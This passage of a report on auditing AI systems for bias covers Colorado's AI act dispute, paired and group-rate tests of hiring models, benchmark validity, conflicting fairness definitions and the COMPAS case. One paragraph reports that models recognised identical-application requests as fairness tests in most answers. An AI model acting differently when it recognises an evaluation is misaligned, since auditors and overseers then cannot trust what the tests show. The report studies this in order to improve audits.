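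Both xAI and the Justice Department also attacked an exemption in the act. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI read this as a safe harbor for building racial preferences into a model. The wording is narrower, because it covers expanding a pool and not choosing people from it, as when a company advertises a job at a women's college. But the act did not define "historical discrimination", and an employer that used AI to show a job advertisement only to women might have tried to claim the exemption. A legislature could delete such an exemption and keep the rest of the law, so this objection does not apply to bias audits in general.

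### The stay and the replacement law

No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, three days after the Justice Department intervened, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) put the case on hold at the request of both sides. The order bars Colorado's attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations of the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do before then. It also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

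The legislature passed one within weeks, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The new law repealed the 2024 act before any company had to comply.

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Deployer's risk policy and yearly impact assessment | Required | Removed |
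| Exemption for increasing diversity | Included | Removed |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Required | Kept |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Kept |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Kept |
| Chance to correct wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | Required | Kept |

The new law still covers tools that only assist a human decision, if they have more than a trivial influence on the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a rejected applicant can learn what role the software played and how to correct inaccurate data about her. She cannot demand the correction of a score or prediction. She can fix wrong employment dates, but if the dates are right and the screener marks her down for a two-year gap, the right to correct data does not help her, even if penalizing gaps mostly hurts women. She could ask for human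 review or sue under ordinary discrimination law, but the 2026 act does not require the employer to compare how men and women fare.

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules before then. The rules were still in draft on October 26, when the state held a hearing on them. xAI has 28 days after their final adoption to ask for an injunction, so companies will probably be subject to the new duties for some time before the attorney general can enforce them.

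In its hearing submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this policy does not bind future decisions. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

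EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* observed that the new act removes many of the provisions challenged in the suit, which could make some or all of the claims moot. xAI could still object to the notices and documents that the law still requires, but the equal protection argument was mainly about the duty and the exemption that Colorado has repealed. The federal campaign has continued. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it.

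### Measuring a gap, adjusting scores and choosing a better model

Finding a disparity is a separate act from correcting it by race or sex, though the equal protection argument treats the two as almost the same. A company can also reduce a disparity without giving anyone a different score because of their group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm with 85 interview places. Its screener picks 50 men and 35 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.7. An auditor can calculate this ratio without changing any applicant's chances. The firm can then respond in several ways.

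It could lower the passing score for women until it picks 47 men and 38 women, which raises the ratio to 0.81. Three women would get interviews with scores that would have disqualified a man, and three men would lose their places because they are men. This is the discrimination the critics mean, and it is already illegal. The 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

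Or the firm could find out why women score lower. Perhaps the screener deducts points for employment gaps, and the firm's records show that people with gaps do the job just as well. If the firm removes the deduction for everyone, the screener might pick 46 men and 39 women, a ratio of 0.85. Some men still lose their places, consistent with the Justice Department's point about limited jobs, but only because the old screener overrated them compared with other applicants. Men with employment gaps also benefit.

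The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam, then thrown out the results because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had earned promotion, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. It added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Critics can fairly cite the case as proof that employers do act on the pressure they describe. But the Court ruled against the city's overreaction and left the duty to avoid disparate impact in place.

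Software makes the line harder to draw. A developer can use data on race or sex during training to penalize a model for gaps between groups, then release a version that takes neither trait as an input and scores everyone by the same formula. Critics can argue that the developer engineered the result by race, while defenders can argue that no applicant gets different treatment. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about this technique.

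The most closely related rulings concern schools. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for top students from each middle school, and the Asian American share of admitted students fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 2023 because the new criteria did not use race, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024 over the objection of two justices. The appeals court's decision favors developers who change the criteria for everyone, but it did not address how they may train a model.

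The pressure to adjust scores depends on how the law is written. If it fined every employer whose impact ratio fell below 0.8, whatever the reason, adjusting scores would be the quickest way to comply, and the Justice Department's argument would be strong. The pressure is much weaker if the law lets employers keep a tool that measures what the job requires, or only requires them to publish the ratio. Bad publicity might still tempt a company to adjust scores quietly, and neither xAI nor the Justice Department offered figures on how often that happens. An auditor could check for this by testing whether the tool uses different cutoffs for different groups.

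### Whether reducing bias makes outputs false

Critics have better evidence for distortion in chatbots and image generators. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it drew historical figures, including America's founders and German soldiers of the Nazi era, as people of various races. The July 2025 order cites similar images as a problem. The DEF CON volunteers also found chatbots that were overprotective of minority groups. These errors occurred without any law requiring developers to reduce bias, so such a law could plausibly produce more of them. Testers therefore have reason to look for overcorrection as well as ordinary bias.

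A hiring tool's unadjusted scores may be inaccurate. Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé screener that had learned from ten years of mostly male applications to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned whom the company used to hire, which is different from who would do the job well, so removing the penalty would have made its scores more accurate.

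Some gaps in pass rates reflect what the job requires. If a warehouse job requires lifting heavy boxes, an accurate strength test will pass a smaller share of women than men, and forcing the rates to be equal would make the test less accurate. Title VII lets the employer defend such a test as necessary for the job. An auditor who looked only at the ratio of pass rates could not tell this test from Amazon's screener, which is a good reason for a law to require evidence about the job as well.

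### The civil rights reply and the courts

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the April 2025 order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. Defenders of disparate impact rely on the 1971 *Griggs* decision, which was aimed at unnecessary barriers to employment. On that view, an employer that drops a useless requirement treats people more as individuals, because it stops rejecting them for something unrelated to their work. The order's stated ideal, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, is "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", and Duke Power's diploma rule in *Griggs* denied that kind of opportunity.

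The Supreme Court has so far kept the doctrine but limited it. In 2015 it ruled five to four that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It also warned that a statistical gap does not support a claim unless the plaintiff identifies a policy that caused it, and that a looser rule could push defendants toward quotas. The Court took the Justice Department's concern about "statistics alone" seriously, and addressed it by requiring better proof.

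The critics' best hope is that today's Court will go further. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. In 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and xAI relied heavily on that decision. But the universities had considered individual applicants' race when choosing whom to admit, and an auditor who compares selection rates does not do that. If the judge in Colorado finds that the repeal has made the equal protection claims moot, courts will have to decide the question in another case, perhaps against the next state that requires companies to reduce disparities.

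## What tests of a system's outputs can and cannot establish

The two sides in the Colorado case disagreed about what a gap between groups proves. Auditors face that question under any law, because most of their evidence on bias comes from output tests, in which they give a system inputs and examine only its outputs. A group-rate test compares how often real applicants from different groups pass. A paired test compares the results of two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. A hiring tool can do well on one test and badly on the other, since a tool whose decisions don't change with the applicant's name can still reject women more often than men.

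### Comparing group rates

A group-rate test of a hiring tool has three steps:

1. The auditor collects the tool's decisions over some period, along with each applicant's race and sex, which employers often don't have.
2. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
3. The auditor checks whether chance could explain the gap.

The third step is necessary because an impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, which meets the four-fifths rule. To find out whether a tool that ignored sex could have produced this gap by luck, the auditor calculates z, which is the gap divided by the typical size of a chance gap:

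z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. The overall rate is 900 out of 2,000, or 0.45, which makes the typical chance gap about 0.022. Dividing the actual gap of 0.10 by 0.022 gives a z of about 4.5. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as this one less than once in 100,000 tries.

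| Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The worst ratio in the table has the weakest evidence behind it. If a tool picked eight of the 20 people in the top row at random, it would pass unequal numbers of men and women about 65% of the time. But a sample this small can't show that the tool is unbiased either. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from women ahead by 22 percentage points to men ahead by 62. With 1,000 people in each group, it runs from men ahead by about 6 points to men ahead by about 14.

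An auditor can work out in advance how many applicants a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true pass rates of 50% and 40% at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 388 people in each group. If the true rates are 50% and 49%, the number rises to about 39,000. Many employers never screen that many people, and even a large one may have few applicants from some groups. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between rates of 50% and 49% is statistically significant (z is about 4.5), but the impact ratio is 0.98 and the difference may matter little in practice. A useful audit report therefore gives the size of the gap and its margin of error as well as the ratio.

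*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test and compares its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, whoever alleges bias needs enough data to overcome the presumption, so a small sample favors the company. EPIC and its allies wanted companies to prove that their products are not harmful, which would reverse the presumption. A vendor might then have to show that the gap in pass rates between two groups is smaller than, for example, 5 percentage points. Even if the tool's true pass rate were 50% for both groups, the vendor would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below that limit.

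*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports a group-rate test on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairings. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared its product with nine general language models. They removed names and contact details from the résumés before any system read them, and counted a candidate as passing if the system's score was at or above its median. For eight of the nine language models, at least one racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Each language model's lowest ratio was between 0.64 and 0.81, compared with 0.96 for Eightfold's product.

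OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, passed 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Its lowest ratio, 0.77, has a margin of error of 0.07, so the true ratio could be above the 0.8 threshold. Choosing the lowest of seven groups' ratios also tends to pick one that is low partly by chance. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the low ratios of all nine models, and some of those ratios were far below 0.8.

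The models weren't given candidates' names, so names can't explain the difference in rates between racial groups. The candidates may have differed in experience or in the jobs they applied for, or the models may have used details that correlate with race, such as the college a candidate attended. A test that only compares group rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Paired tests

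Researchers isolate the effect of a name by holding qualifications fixed. The best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), tested human employers. The economists randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them in response to help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

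Software makes this experiment easier. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names might notice, but a researcher can send a language model both copies in separate requests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models in this way:

1. They took about 6,000 real job ads and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
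2. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to calling each candidate back.
3. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 of those pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the callback rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for White names. If names made no difference, about 698 pairs should have gone each way, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that.

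Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If Gao and colleagues had compared two separate groups of 24,024 people with pass rates near 50%, the same gap would have given a z-score of only about 4.7, because differences in qualifications would have added noise.

The model's gap was about the same as one found among human recruiters. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

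A paired test is better suited to finding disparate treatment, and a group-rate test to finding disparate impact. A screener that deducts points for employment gaps would give a man and a woman with identical résumés the same score and pass a paired test, even if it rejected far more women overall. A group-rate test can miss a tool that scores names differently. The tool might mark down one group's résumés for something irrelevant but favor that group's names, and the two errors could cancel out.

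### Conflicting results from language models

Early studies of language models in hiring had conflicting results. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, Johann Gaebler and colleagues found moderate race and gender disparities in assessments of teaching applicants in 2024. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had a GPT model rate roughly 361,000 résumés, and it tended to score women higher and Black men lower. Developers have since released several new generations of models, so these findings are now mostly of historical interest.

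Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias had changed. None of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later significantly favored White names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favored Black names by about 0.4 points, but those gaps were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The remaining four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

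The authors think developers' later training caused the shift, which would fit the critics' worry about overcorrection. But they did not test that explanation, and their evidence of a reversal depends on a single model from 2023.

Larger gaps appeared when researchers made the task more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that included instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details came from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Whenever bias appeared, it favored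 Black over White candidates and women over men.

Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the result, but the gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed those phrases. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could have reported either no bias or a great deal, depending on which one.

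GPT-4o's results also show that a bias finding can depend on the type of test. The model passed Black candidates slightly less often than White ones in Eightfold's test, but favored Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks changed only the signs of race on a résumé. Both results can be correct, because Eightfold compared candidates with different résumés and no visible names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models and found very little bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using applications that differed only in the name. When the models gave a yes or no on job applicants, those with Black names did worse by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Even if names made no difference, about two of the 36 planned comparisons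 between groups would be expected to look significant at the 5% level, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant. The order of the candidates had at least as much effect as race. When a model ranked four people, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place.

This is fairly good evidence against large, consistent name effects in those models, but it doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without a company's details, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost nothing in that setting.

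A test's result also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Keita and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. In the callback tests, most models had favored women. A model could in principle recommend women for interview slightly more often and also suggest lower pay for them.

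But the male and female versions also differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers reran 300 résumés on four of the models, using the same descriptions for both sexes. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four. When they acted as senior experts, this happened in only one. The descriptions therefore caused some of the original gap.

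### What a test result leaves open

A well-run output test can establish that one version of a system treats groups differently when given certain inputs and instructions. That can justify an investigation, and a large gap in a paired test is hard for a vendor to explain away. Whether the difference is unfair depends on the standard that the law or the auditor applies.

The test usually does not reveal the cause. A name can suggest a person's education, income or citizenship as well as race, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to any of these. Asking the model to explain its decision may not reveal the cause either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) similarly reports that five of seven models favored women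 on a hiring task without mentioning gender in their reasoning. An auditor with inside access can sometimes trace a reaction to the model's internal workings. According to Cen and Alur, querying a system also cannot reveal what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

The way a test indicates a user's race can change which group the model appears to favor. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They indicated the user's race by a name, an explicit label, dialect or an earlier conversation. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some of these cues produced more favorable answers for Black users and others less favorable ones. Names made almost no difference on average. An auditor who used only names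 might therefore have passed a model that gives different advice to people who write in African American English.

An output test also can't show what happens once people act on the output. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared candidate lists produced by recruiters, by AI and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer on gender than those from AI alone, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked through the AI's recommendations before searching for more candidates themselves. A test of the AI alone would have overstated the imbalance in the final lists. In another workplace, recruiters might make an imbalance worse, for example by looking only at the top few names. The study covered only gender, and Kaya works for a Danish recruitment company, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

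Results for one use don't necessarily apply to another, even within hiring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés containing small details irrelevant to the job. The models departed further from equal treatment when they scored résumés for a shortlist than when they compared two at a time. The two measures define equal treatment differently, so the sizes of the departures are hard to compare, but an employer can't assume that a good result in one format will hold in the other.

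Results for one group do not apply to another. Most of these studies cover race and gender, while the collective action against Workday concerns age. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments on human employers that found discrimination against older and disabled candidates to be at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. An audit that covers only race and sex would miss discrimination based on age or disability.

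A test also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, so a yearly audit could easily describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. Gao and colleagues found that the gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favor of White names (GPT-3.5-turbo) to 0.6 points in favor of Black names (GPT-4o-mini) to no significant gap (GPT-5.4-mini). *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a study of models that screen job applicants, recommends repeating the evaluation after every update. It also recommends using real applicant data, because altered résumés do not measure a tool's impact on an actual pool of applicants.

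A test that finds no bias does not prove that a system is free of it. To learn how small an effect their ranking test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the data. When they planted a disparity of half a place in the rankings, they measured 0.48. When they planted one of a tenth of a place, they measured 0.08, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero. An auditor who reports no bias without a check of this kind may have run a test that was too weak to detect it.

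Models can also recognize some tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications with identical content, the models ranked all four people equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers. They may not have been hiding a preference, because equal ranks are the sensible answer for equal applications, and they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby. But such a test does not show how a model ranks people whose applications differ. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications, only 2% of the models' answers mentioned a test of bias, so auditors can avoid most of this problem by making their tests look more like ordinary work.

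### Scoring free text

An auditor can count yes and no answers, but many people use language models to write summaries, letters or advice. To test such text for bias, the auditor needs a rule for scoring it, and different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same text.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used one of the simpler rules. They asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, for each of 40 occupations, half with mostly male and half with mostly female workers. Because a model can write a different story each time, they generated 30 or 64 stories per occupation. They classified a story as male if more than half its gendered pronouns were male, and discarded stories without any. They then calculated three scores:

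- Neutrality is the average distance from an equal split between male and female stories, whichever sex is ahead.
- Skew is the average lead of male over female stories.
- Stereotype is the average lead of stories that match the occupation's majority sex over stories that don't.

The scores can differ sharply for the same model, as some simple hypothetical cases show.

| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
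|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the 20 mostly male jobs, women in the 20 mostly female jobs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men in all 40 jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Men and women equally often in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer could make the first model look perfect by reporting only skew, or the second by reporting only the stereotype score. None of the scores would detect the bias in a story in which the girl becomes a surgeon but needs a man's help with every operation.

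Counting words can also measure the wrong thing. Keita and colleagues had models write short recommendations from résumés and found that those for women used more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting a capacity to act, as a biased writer might. But the models were largely repeating what they had read, since the difference shrank sharply once the researchers removed the descriptive words they had put in the résumés.

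Auditors can instead have people or another language model judge each text. Judges can notice a condescending tone that a word count misses, but they may disagree about it, and a language model may have its own biases. Text that isn't itself a decision can still affect one. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined résumé summaries written for applicants who differed only in name, and found that changes in how the summaries framed a candidate could destabilize later hiring decisions.

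### Whether benchmark scores predict bias in use

Developers of general models often report bias with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, is widely used. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that this cannot be determined from the text. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly.

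In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether the BBQ benchmark measures bias by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If it did, models that did well on BBQ should also have done well on other bias benchmarks. But the models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ score by making it better at reasoning, without making it less biased. This matters for public disclosure because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

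Other bias benchmarks agree only weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues found that the race and gender versions of a single benchmark ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks for gender did. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues at IBM, 2025) likewise found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently. A company therefore can't use one score to show that its model is unbiased in general. Each benchmark may still be valid, since stereotyping in stories and unfairness in salary advice may be separate problems.

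Small changes in wording can also alter the scores. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, changing only how they labeled the answer choices and whether the model answered before or after explaining itself. On BBQ questions about physical appearance, one model's bias score ranged from 0.122 to -0.002, where zero is fair. The second score is practically zero, so the researchers' description of a 57-fold difference with a change of direction makes the gap sound more dramatic than it is. But an auditor using one format would have found some bias, and an auditor using another would have found none. In some categories, models moved through the whole range of the rankings as the format changed. A law that set a maximum benchmark score would have to specify the format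 too, and companies could then train their models for that format.

Lum and colleagues made the most direct comparison between benchmarks and realistic use. They adapted three short tests of gender stereotypes from existing research. In one, the model decided whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to a physician or a secretary. They compared the results with the same kinds of scores for three longer tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English.

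Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of a writing task and a score, about as often as a model picked at random would have been.

The study covered seven models, all now old, and only stereotypes about gender and jobs. The researchers also wrote the realistic tasks themselves, so they compared one set of tests with another and did not measure harm to users. Later work gives little reason to trust the short tests more. A 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters*, found that only about half the papers introducing them discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) says that tests built from fill-in-the-blank templates don't resemble real conversations with a chatbot.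 It also says such tests make it hard to tell whether a model only knows about a stereotype or acts on it.

More realistic tests help only partly. Lum and colleagues found that results on their three writing tasks hardly predicted one another either, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write skewed English exercises. An auditor can test a résumé screener on the one job it does, but for a general chatbot the auditor would have to choose a few uses out of thousands and could draw conclusions only about those.

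## Against what standard a system should be judged

An auditor can run a sound test, find a large gap between groups and still not know whether the system is unfair, because there may be a good reason for the gap. To decide, the auditor needs a standard that states what should be equal between the groups and how much inequality is acceptable. Researchers proved in 2016 that several reasonable standards contradict one another. A law that requires "fair" software without choosing between them leaves the choice to the auditor, or to the company that hires the auditor.

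### Three definitions of fairness

The definitions are easiest to explain for software that makes a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict which defendants the police will arrest again within two years. The tool labels each defendant high or low risk, and two years later each label has turned out right or wrong.

| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
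| Labeled low risk | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

An auditor can count the defendants in each box, separately for each race or sex, and ask for equality in any of these quantities:

- The selection rate is (TP + FP) ÷ all defendants in the group. If it is equal, the tool labels the same share of each group high risk. The four-fifths rule compares rates of this kind.
- The error rates are the false positive rate, FPR = FP ÷ (FP + TN), and the false negative rate, FNR = FN ÷ (FN + TP). The FPR is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool wrongly labeled high risk. The FNR is the share of people with a new arrest whom it wrongly labeled low risk.
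- The positive predictive value, PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP), is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct.

People in different positions have reason to prefer different definitions of fairness. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, her chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. A judge wants equal positive predictive value, because otherwise the same label would imply different risks for White and Black defendants. Equal selection rates appeal most to someone who thinks that the groups don't differ in what the tool predicts, or that any difference comes from past injustice that the court should not compound.

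In hiring, the positive label is the favorable one, so the error that hurts applicants is a false negative, the rejection of someone who would have done the job well. Employers almost never learn of these errors, because they don't see rejected applicants at work. Auditors of hiring tools can therefore rarely calculate error rates, which is a practical reason to rely on selection rates.

### Why the definitions conflict

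In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the quantities are tied together by simple arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who have a new arrest, so p/(1 − p) is the number of people with a new arrest for every person without one. Multiplying this by 1 − FNR, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flags, gives the number of correct flags per person without a new arrest. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false alarms per correct flag, gives the number of false alarms per person without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate.

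Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are arrested again and the tool labels 400 of them high-risk. Since 80% of its high-risk labels are correct, it must also wrongly label 100 of the 500 people who are not arrested again, a false positive rate of 0.20. In group B the base rate is 0.2, so the tool correctly labels 160 of the 200 people who are arrested again and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 0.05. A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who are not arrested again are four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B.

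Changing the tool to remove this gap creates another. In the table, group A's results stay fixed and only the tool's treatment of group B changes.

| What is equal | Selection rate (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | FNR (A, B) | PPV (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Both error rates | 0.50, 0.32 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.38 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.40 |

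If error rates are equal across groups, half the high-risk labels in group B are wrong. If selection rates are equal instead, at least 60% of those labels are wrong, even if the tool flags everyone in group B who is arrested again.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for tools that produce scores instead of labels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of the predicted outcome in every group, people who have that outcome should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, so better engineering can reduce errors but can't remove the conflict unless it makes the tool perfect. Even a perfect tool would select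 different shares of people from groups with different base rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, risk-assessment software that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against Black defendants, and that courts were increasingly using such scores to inform decisions about who could go free, including bond amounts. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the reporters compared defendants' scores with their records over the following two years.

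| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk labels that proved correct (PPV) | 59% | 63% |
| No new offense, but labeled higher risk (FPR) | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| New offense, but labeled lower risk (FNR) | 47.7% | 28.0% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe emphasized that the labels were about equally reliable for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also rejected the charge of bias. The tool's defenders argued that an unbiased predictor would produce unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffended at different rates.

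Both sides' calculations were correct. Putting ProPublica's figures into Chouldechova's formula gives base rates of about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. Because these rates differ, a tool whose higher-risk labels are imperfect but equally reliable for both races must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied a date cutoff, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake doesn't settle the dispute, because it changes the positive predictive value but has little effect on the error rates, so the gap in error rates that ProPublica emphasized remains.

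A more serious problem is that the records show arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A court that insisted on equal positive predictive value would treat that part as a real difference in risk. Requiring equal error rates doesn't solve this problem, because auditors calculate them from the same records. But there is a good case for a court to give the false positive rate more weight when a false positive can take away someone's freedom than when it only leads to an offer of drug treatment.

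### Four ways to write a standard into law

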